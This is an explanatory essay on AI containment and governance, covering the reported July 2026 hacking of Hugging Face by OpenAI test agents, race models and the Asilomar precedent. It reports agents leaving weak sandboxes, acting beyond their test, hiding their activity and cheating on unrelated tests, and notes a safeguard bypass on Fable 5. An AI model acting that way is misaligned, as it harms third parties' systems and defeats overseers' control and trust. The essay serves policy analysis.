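# Containing AI when national governments are slow to act

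## What containment means and what has to be contained

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a dangerous technology within limits that people can enforce. Some limits are physical, such as keeping an AI system on a computer with no internet connection. Others are legal or institutional, such as inspections, a duty to report accidents, or an agreement between companies or countries to stop at a certain point. Most serious proposals combine physical limits with legal ones, because one company's secure laboratory does little good if its competitors have no reason to build their own.

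Containing AI has grown urgent because frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have moved from programs that answer questions to agents. Agents plan and carry out tasks of many steps, use software tools and need little human help. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into another company's systems. Most people would expect national governments to set the rules for a danger like this, but governments have so far done so slowly, in part or not at all. In the meantime, developers, auditors, courts, insurers, US states and groups of smaller countries all have some power over the problem. Earlier efforts to contain shared dangers, from ozone loss to nuclear weapons, offer some guidance on how to use that power.

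### Isolating a system and controlling a technology

Engineers use "containment" to mean isolating a system. A developer that wants to know whether a model can attack computers runs it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should prevent the model's actions from affecting anything outside. Some sandboxes allow a little internet traffic, since many useful tasks require it. A stricter option is an air gap, in which the operator cuts a machine or a whole network off from all outside networks, either physically or through the network's configuration. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter in October 2026 asking developers to air-gap, by default, any model capable of cyberattacks until safer ways of connecting such models have become standard. However, a developer cannot use or fully test an air-gapped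 model on work that needs a connection.

The wider meaning of containment comes mostly from *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They have in mind an "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" that works at every level, from computer code to treaties. In an extract from the book, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, Suleyman (2023) adds that the control should extend to any stage of development or deployment, and that it sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place.

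A sandbox is therefore one part of containment in Suleyman's sense, and a company could get that part right while containment as a whole failed. Suppose one developer builds an excellent sandbox at great expense, and a rival, short of money and a few months behind, skips it. The technology is then still uncontained, even though the first developer has contained its own model.

### Why Suleyman thinks containment necessary and hard

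Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, so he is arguing for restraint on an industry that pays him. He argues from history that nearly every important technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads, and its makers lose control over what people do with it. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. Suleyman argues that more powerful technologies become a deeper part of daily life and have larger unplanned effects, so the need for containment grows with capability.

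He thinks that with AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living things), those effects could include engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on a scale nobody has seen. Each may be unlikely, but the damage would be so great that he considers even a slim chance worth urgent attention.

He also rejects giving the technology up, because he expects societies that stop innovating to decay and wants the medicines and clean energy that AI might deliver. A government could try to prevent every misuse by watching everyone all the time, but he regards that as a disaster too. In what he calls "the dilemma," a powerful generation of technology leads to either catastrophe or dystopia, and containment is supposed to keep open a narrow path between them.

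Four features of the new technologies make them hard to contain. They are general, so the same system can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. They are asymmetric, so a small group can do disproportionate damage. They also improve very fast and act with increasing autonomy. Suleyman sees strong incentives to keep developing them in the rivalry between states, the enormous profits and a research culture that prizes openness. He adds a psychological obstacle, "pessimism aversion", which is the habit of looking away from dark possibilities. As an example, he describes a seminar where a professor explained that cheap DNA synthesisers might soon let one person start a pandemic. The audience squirmed and raised objections, and then everyone, including Suleyman, went out to dinner.

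In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2023) apply the argument to international politics. They argue that nuclear arms control, which advocates of a global agreement often cite, is a poor precedent because people can copy or steal an AI model far more easily than a bomb, and because private companies hold the models. Meta's language model Llama-1, for example, leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. Because models can spread this easily, they see little use in regulating AI in some countries while others leave it unregulated.

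Suleyman argues more convincingly that containment is needed than that it is feasible. His first chapter is titled "Containment is not possible" and a later one "Containment must be possible", but showing that containment is necessary does not show that it can be achieved. A review in Issues in Science and Technology warned that professional historians would find his picture of technology as an unstoppable wave simplistic. If it is, containment may be less hopeless than his first chapter suggests.

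Another objection, which bears on what anyone can do while governments hesitate, is to Suleyman's placing most of his hope in a stronger nation-state. Reviewers for NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, accepted his account of the problem but rejected this part of the remedy because they thought it inadequate to treat the state as the only possible container. The book leaves some room for their view. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes a passage in which he calls buying time "invaluable" because it allows people to test an off switch, build better defences or "even just get that bill passed". By that standard, a partial or temporary arrangement by companies, courts or a few small countries can be worth having even if it never amounts to full control.

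### A shared threat: the attack on Hugging Face

A shared threat is a danger that crosses borders, so no single government bears all the harm or can remove the danger alone. For example, gases from refrigerators in one country damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. For AI, the most instructive case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share.

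The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, had checked that its software packages were clean, and had reported the matter to the police. Its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, had detected the intrusion. Its staff could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous system of agents had run the whole operation, but they could not tell whose system it was.

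OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during a test. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Smith relays a Reuters report that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI connected it with its own agents only several days later, but cautions that the timeline is unsettled. In other accounts, the attack lasted six days.

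By 29 July, Fortune (2026) had confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also entered the systems of Modal Labs, another technology company. OpenAI put the total affected at four accounts on four public services, which it did not name. OpenAI (2026) said the same day that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of 26 August, reported that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it had never released.

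Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, but METR's findings, published the same day, put the number much higher. METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some news reports have since confused the two numbers and wrongly said that all 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some information after this round of reports.

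There are reasons to treat the incident as a shared threat, although the confirmed damage alone could defensibly be described as an accident at one American company that harmed another. OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face in New York, and nobody has shown harm to the public. But Hugging Face distributes software to developers around the world, so an intruder that had altered its public models could have spread the damage to users in many countries within hours. dpa-AFX also lists later hacking incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the Greek news site Newsbeast mentions one involving models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments cannot give orders to laboratories in each other's countries.

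The response to the attack also involved more than one country. When Hugging Face's investigators gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on their own machines.

Few countries have the means to learn from such an event. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses. A government without such a system will probably hear of the next attack from the press or the victim.

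### Who has the power to act

National governments hold the strongest tools for containing AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, lists their powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. But a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman complains that much writing on the subject keeps saying what "we" should do, when the people who hold these different powers have little reason to use them for a common end. It therefore helps to specify who can force whom to do what.

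| Actor | What it can compel | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Isolation, tests and pauses in their own laboratories; terms for customers and suppliers | At their competitors |
| Auditors and evaluators | Nothing by themselves, though they can refuse a favourable report | Where neither contract nor law gives them access |
| States and cities | Reporting duties, fines and conditions on public purchases in their territory | Where national law displaces theirs |
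| Foreign markets | Compliance as the price of selling there | At companies willing to leave the market |
| Courts | Damages, disclosure of documents, orders to stop | Usually, where nobody has yet suffered harm or sued |
| Insurers | Safeguards as a condition of cover | At developers that go without insurance |
| Coalitions of governments | Common rules and shared testing among members | At non-members |
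| Scientists | Nothing; they can publish evidence, warn and refuse work | Where nobody in power listens |

The July attack exposes a weakness that several rows share. The model mainly responsible was being tested inside OpenAI and was not on sale. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the market would not have covered it, and neither would an insurer's or auditor's contract limited to released products.

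National governments were far apart on containment in the last quarter of 2026. The United States relied on the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies that has no formal means of enforcement, according to a Reuters report of 13 October carried by CNA. In the European Union, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The United Kingdom has a public body, the AI Security Institute, that tests advanced models, but its early access to American models depended on Washington. The Trump administration had blocked US laboratories from granting that access, and lifted the block only on 11 October. China's position is harder to read. In November, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference called for countries to coordinate their evaluations, checks on safety commitments and incident reports. Experts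 from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but the text states that it represents no country's position. It indicates what Chinese and foreign experts can discuss together, but is weak evidence of what the Chinese state would accept.

### The dispute over how grave the threat is

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed the neural networks behind current AI, signed the October letter. Both had also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter makes a more limited case. Its signatories point out that several organisations have let models get past weak sandboxes and into other people's systems. Unless practices change, they expect more such incidents, with far worse damage to critical infrastructure. They consider voluntary promises by companies inadequate, and want independent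 oversight and an international body that sets containment standards and keeps a register of failures, which it would eventually publish.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not point to a danger to human existence. Security practitioners give him some support. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the lasting lessons of the July attack were old ones about isolating code and guarding credentials, and that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. The letter's signatories also concede part of his point, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" in a passage quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call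 For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

The two camps agree that the sandboxes were poor but differ over how much that explains. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and METR found that the testers had mistakenly given some agents an impossible task. LeCun sees these as faults that competent engineers can correct. But a poor sandbox explains only why the agents were able to leave, not why they tried. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* recounts that in many of their messages agents stated that the attack lay outside the test, and that with few exceptions they joined in anyway. Many tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI also reported cheating in tests that had nothing to do with hacking, including one on a protein database and one on a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour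 of AI agents, took this as a hint that the problem has deeper causes. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operation.

None of this is evidence that AI will destroy humanity. The argument that incidents like stolen credentials could lead to extinction depends on claims about systems that do not yet exist. The World Internet Conference lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks, but admits that the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. Still, "engineering failure" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the failures happened more than once, at some of the richest and most technically able companies in the world. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded in a statement that no single company working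 in secret will solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

This disagreement will matter more for the design of containment in the future. If LeCun is right, a good sandbox and ordinary discipline should be enough, and the remaining problem is making every developer pay for them. If Hinton and Bengio are right, the barriers have to improve as fast as the models do, and someone needs the authority to stop a developer whose barriers have fallen behind.

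## Finding out why governments are not acting

Most national governments have not given anyone the authority to stop a dangerous AI developer, though they could. Before choosing a remedy, it helps to find out what is holding a particular government back on a particular question. Campaigners often blame a lack of political will and respond with petitions and open letters. A petition will not give a ministry the engineers it needs to test a model, and a president who expects China to race ahead regardless may agree with the petition and still not act.

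### Four causes of delay

A government may not know how serious a danger is. It may know, but lack the staff, money or legal powers to respond. It may have all of these but give priority to something else, such as economic growth or the goodwill of its technology companies. Or it may want to act but fear that rivals will keep developing AI and overtake it.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 report for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues describe obstacles of all four kinds. On knowledge, they point out that companies do most of the technical evaluation of their own models, and only a handful of public institutes can check the results. Developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about what a system can do, and security reasons not to reveal its weaknesses. Public trust in scientific institutions has also fallen, so governments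 struggle to agree even on what counts as evidence.

Their spending figures concern governments' capacity to act. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, which they reckon is less than major laboratories spend in a week. They compare these sums with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. That estimate, from December 2025, already looks low. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the plans of just four companies at about $725 billion. The technology industry also reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels alone in 2025, up by more than half in four years.

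These comparisons overstate the gap that governments need to close. Most of the $527 billion goes to chips and buildings, and inspectors can examine a model without building one. But they still need access, some computing power and people who understand the system, and governments are short of those too. An essay in Just Security, written while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, reported that around 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier.

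Governments lack the will to act more often than officials like to admit. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States currently prefers to shield its industry from any regulation. The British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the large general-purpose models that other products depend on.

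Fear of rivals is strongest between the United States and China. Leaders in both countries believe that whoever wins the race to advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage. According to the Chatham House report, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Both fear and a lack of will hold the United States back, since it could regulate its own companies without a treaty and has mostly chosen not to.

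A government that doesn't want to act can always blame fear of a rival, so it helps to ask what it would do if the rival credibly agreed to stop. If it still refused to act, the rival was an excuse. The same question works for companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that a questioner at the World Economic Forum in January asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers suggest fear of competitors rather than a lack of will, but they committed neither man to anything, and only a concrete offer from a rival would test them.

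A government's behaviour can show whether it lacks capacity or knowledge. Officials who leave existing powers unused are probably not held back by a shortage of powers. If policy stays the same after new evidence arrives, ignorance was not the main problem. Most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined have no stable system for reporting AI incidents, so in those countries a lack of capacity causes the lack of knowledge.

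Ignorance can also make parties fear that others will not cooperate. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments with climate games in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know where the danger point lies, investment collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player becomes less sure that the others will invest, and so invests less. Better evidence about when a model becomes dangerous could therefore ease a standoff that looks purely political.

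### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Some delay comes from the nature of new technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could control it easily but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

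More research into risks is the natural response, and many governments have set up institutes to do it. Collingridge had less faith in prediction. The Just Security essay explains that he thought it more promising to keep decisions flexible, so that a society could reverse them once it learned more. The essay warns that this can mean acting too late to prevent harm.

For AI, his advice favours releases that can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, but it cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once it has published them. A government that is unsure how dangerous a system is thus has more reason to worry about publication than about a service that can be shut down, and it does not have to settle the dispute between LeCun and Hinton first.

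### Which kind of shared problem AI poses

Whether one hesitant government matters depends on how different countries' actions combine. The economist Scott Barrett classified shared problems this way in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and four of his types are relevant to AI.

Some problems can be solved for everyone by one successful effort. Jonas Salk's team developed a polio vaccine that was shown to work in a large American trial in 1954, and other countries could then use it without repeating the discovery. Other problems are solved only if every country succeeds. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so the eradication campaign had to succeed everywhere, including Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Protecting the ozone layer depended on countries' total effort, because the damage came from the world's combined emissions of certain gases,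 which governments agreed to cut in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Nuclear testing required mutual restraint. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, although France and China tested there for years afterwards.

AI fits more than one of these types. Developing a better method for controlling models would be a best single effort, at least at the start, because one laboratory or government could pay for the research and everyone could copy it. Defence against everyday AI-assisted crime looks more like total effort, since each repaired system and shared warning reduces the harm a little. Mengesha adds that each company does too little of this preparation because the benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby.

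The most serious risks, such as a highly capable model escaping its developer's control, look like weakest-link problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) invokes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. The problem is easier than smallpox in one respect, because very few countries host a frontier developer. The list of possible weak links is therefore short, although it will grow as training becomes cheaper.

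Containing AI is harder than eradicating smallpox in one respect. The countries where smallpox survived wanted to be rid of it but lacked the means, so vaccine, money and trained staff could solve the problem. A careless AI developer may already have money and expertise, and be careless because taking care would mean losing the lead. More money and advice will not change that. Containment then depends both on the least careful developer and on rivals agreeing to restrain themselves. This combination is the main reason to study the incentives of racing countries more closely.

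### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The numbers below are invented and show how much one country values each outcome. The other country faces the same choice with the same values.

| One country's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

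Now suppose that any country that races incurs a penalty, such as lost trade. With a penalty of 1.5, racing is worth 2.5 against a country that restrains and −0.5 against one that races. Restraint is worth 3 and 0 in the same cases, so it is better in both. The penalty has to exceed 1 because, without a penalty, racing gains a country exactly 1 whatever the other does. With a penalty of 0.5, both countries would still race and both would incur the penalty.

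Without the penalty, the lone racer's gain could instead fall from 4 to 2 if governments came to believe that a country racing alone might well lose control of what it built. Each country then does better to show restraint if the other does (3 against 2), but to race if the other races (1 against 0). Both countries showing restraint is now a stable outcome, but so is both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

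If the other country restrains itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is one half, so restraint is the better choice for a country that is more than 50% sure the other will restrain itself. In this version, trust matters a great deal, and so do the inspections that might create it.

Small penalties also help in this game. A penalty of 0.5, which achieved nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers the required confidence from 50% to 25%. A diplomat who mistakes one game for the other could waste years building trust between countries that would cheat anyway, or threaten sanctions where reliable information would have been enough.

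### What formal models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

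If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a 1-in-*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety a little raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which falls to zero once µ reaches *en*.

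With µ at 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. In the formula, halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk. It would not disappear in the real world, but the direction makes sense: fewer and friendlier competitors have less reason to skimp on safety, as do competitors whose success depends mostly on skill. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

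The model's strangest result is that information increases the danger. For two fully hostile teams with µ at 1, the risk rises from one half to two thirds when each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds if they also learn each other's. This may be weaker evidence against transparency than it seems, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

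Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can respond to each other. Each pushes a technology forward until it chooses to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops, as in the second version of the two-country game. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. But if firms learn this slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

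Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium (an outcome in which no firm gains by changing its plan alone) ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Detection helps again only when it becomes faster still, so a moderately fast inspection system could work less well than its designers expect.

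*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either can happen. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier, although even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. This is a practical concern, since the July attack on Hugging Face mainly involved an AI model that OpenAI had never released.

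Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. The states' choices then depend mainly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race. If they fear it far more, both pause without needing an agreement. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In another case, the leading country pauses and the trailing one takes the opportunity to race.

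The paper argues that the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but improving, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Much of its evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what presidents and generals believe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

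*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. The disaster would hurt both players whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect either one's choice between moving first and letting the other do so. The disagreement is over whether a country makes itself safer by pausing. Pausing protects it little if its rival will race just as recklessly either way. Pausing protects it much more if doing so also slows the rival or removes one of two likely sources of disaster.

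Supporters of racing usually assume that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this because racing raises the risks, may bring smaller gains than its advocates expect, and makes opponents more likely to race as well. A government cannot use any of these models to determine which game it is in, because none of them bases its payoffs on the behaviour of real states. The models do narrow down what a government needs to find out: how much a lone racer would gain, how likely it is to cause a disaster, and how quickly others would notice.

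### A government that acted overnight

The US government acted quickly in June 2026, contrary to the assumption so far that governments are slow. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

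The Commerce Department used export controls, the existing rules on selling sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, so it needed no new law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also leads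 to more refusals of harmless requests.

The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day after a 19-day absence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

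The United States was able and willing to stop a model within hours, but it had no agreed test for deciding when to do so. TechCentral reports that Anthropic complained the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook, and that the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" to use against any inconvenient company. Some European lawmakers called the order a kill switch in Washington's hands.

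The speed also depended on a single American company controlling the model, running it as a service and obeying the order. The same order could not have recalled published weights or bound a Chinese laboratory. It is therefore too broad to say that governments are slow. The American executive can act very fast in what it regards as a national security emergency, while the slower work of setting standards for every developer goes undone.

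### When waiting is wise

The Fable 5 episode also gives some support to those who would rather wait. If Anthropic's account is right, the government shut down a widely used service over abilities that people could already get elsewhere. Mengesha notes that false alarms make a warning system less credible and create pressure to relax it, so an early, badly aimed rule can make a later, better one harder to pass.

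Smaller countries have a further reason to wait. The Just Security essay calls their caution rational because they mostly have to follow rules made elsewhere, and strict rules of their own may only send developers abroad. It also concedes that fears about AI may prove overblown, or that AI may help solve some of the problems. People who share LeCun's view would add that engineers can fix bad sandboxes faster than parliaments can pass laws.

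Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime and it is still possible to act later. A country without incident reports or independent testers will know little more next year than it does now, and a developer may meanwhile publish a model that nobody can withdraw. The case for delay is therefore strong for detailed, permanent rules written in ignorance, but weak for funding tests, requiring reports or drafting emergency measures in advance, since those are easy to reverse and make the wait more useful.

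### Choosing a mechanism to fit the cause

A single government may need more than one row of this table, and its position can change after an election or an accident.

| Diagnosis | Mechanism to try first | What will probably disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do not know how serious the danger is | Incident reports and independent evaluators with access to unreleased models | Penalties, before anyone can say what deserves one |
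| Officials know, but cannot test models or enforce rules | An industry-funded oversight body under public supervision | New legal duties without staff |
| The government could act but prefers not to | State law, foreign market rules, courts and insurers | More technical advice |
| The government fears rivals, and racing pays even if they restrain | A coalition that can impose penalties larger than the gain | Trust-building talks on their own |
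| The government fears rivals, but would restrain if they did | Fast, reliable verification and matching steps by both sides | Appeals to one country to go first |
| One careless developer could endanger everyone | A common containment standard, with help for those who cannot meet it and pressure on those who will not | An agreement among the careful |
| The government acts quickly but without rules | Triggers agreed in advance, and prompt review of emergency orders | Still broader emergency powers |

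## Writing a containment standard that developers will accept

A containment standard is a written rule for how developers must isolate, test and monitor a model of a given capability, and when they must shut it down. If the least careful developer can endanger everyone, all developers need to follow the same standard. No law yet imposes such a standard on every frontier developer, so for now companies have to adopt it themselves and keep to it when it becomes expensive. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, before any legislature had acted.

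### How biologists contained recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

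In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, but laboratories around the world appear to have complied.

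In February 1975, around 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium. One evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be sued if their organisms made someone ill, which helped focus the participants' attention. The next day, with few dissenters, the participants approved a statement whose main rule was that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and ruled out a few for the time being, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

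The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary careful laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers on the way out. It also defined three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the bacterium would survive outside the laboratory. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under test conditions. EK3 strains had to pass further tests in animals.

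Each type of experiment required a certain combination of laboratory and bacterial strain, and a stronger barrier in one could make up for a weaker barrier in the other. For example, a researcher who wanted to insert random pieces of primate DNA into bacteria could use a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

For AI, the sandbox corresponds to the laboratory walls, and a model that is less able or less inclined to do harm corresponds to the weakened bacterium. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar trade. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment later, when people use the model for real work. But no test of alignment yields a figure like the one in 100 million that biologists could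 get by counting surviving bacteria, so a developer has much weaker grounds for relaxing the isolation of a model that seems well behaved.

### Why the biologists' rules held

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew each other. The moratorium lasted about seven months, so nobody gave up much by following it. Afterwards the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval, he lost some of his grants.

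AI also has few frontier developers, but they get their money from investors and customers, who have no comparable reason to insist on caution. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

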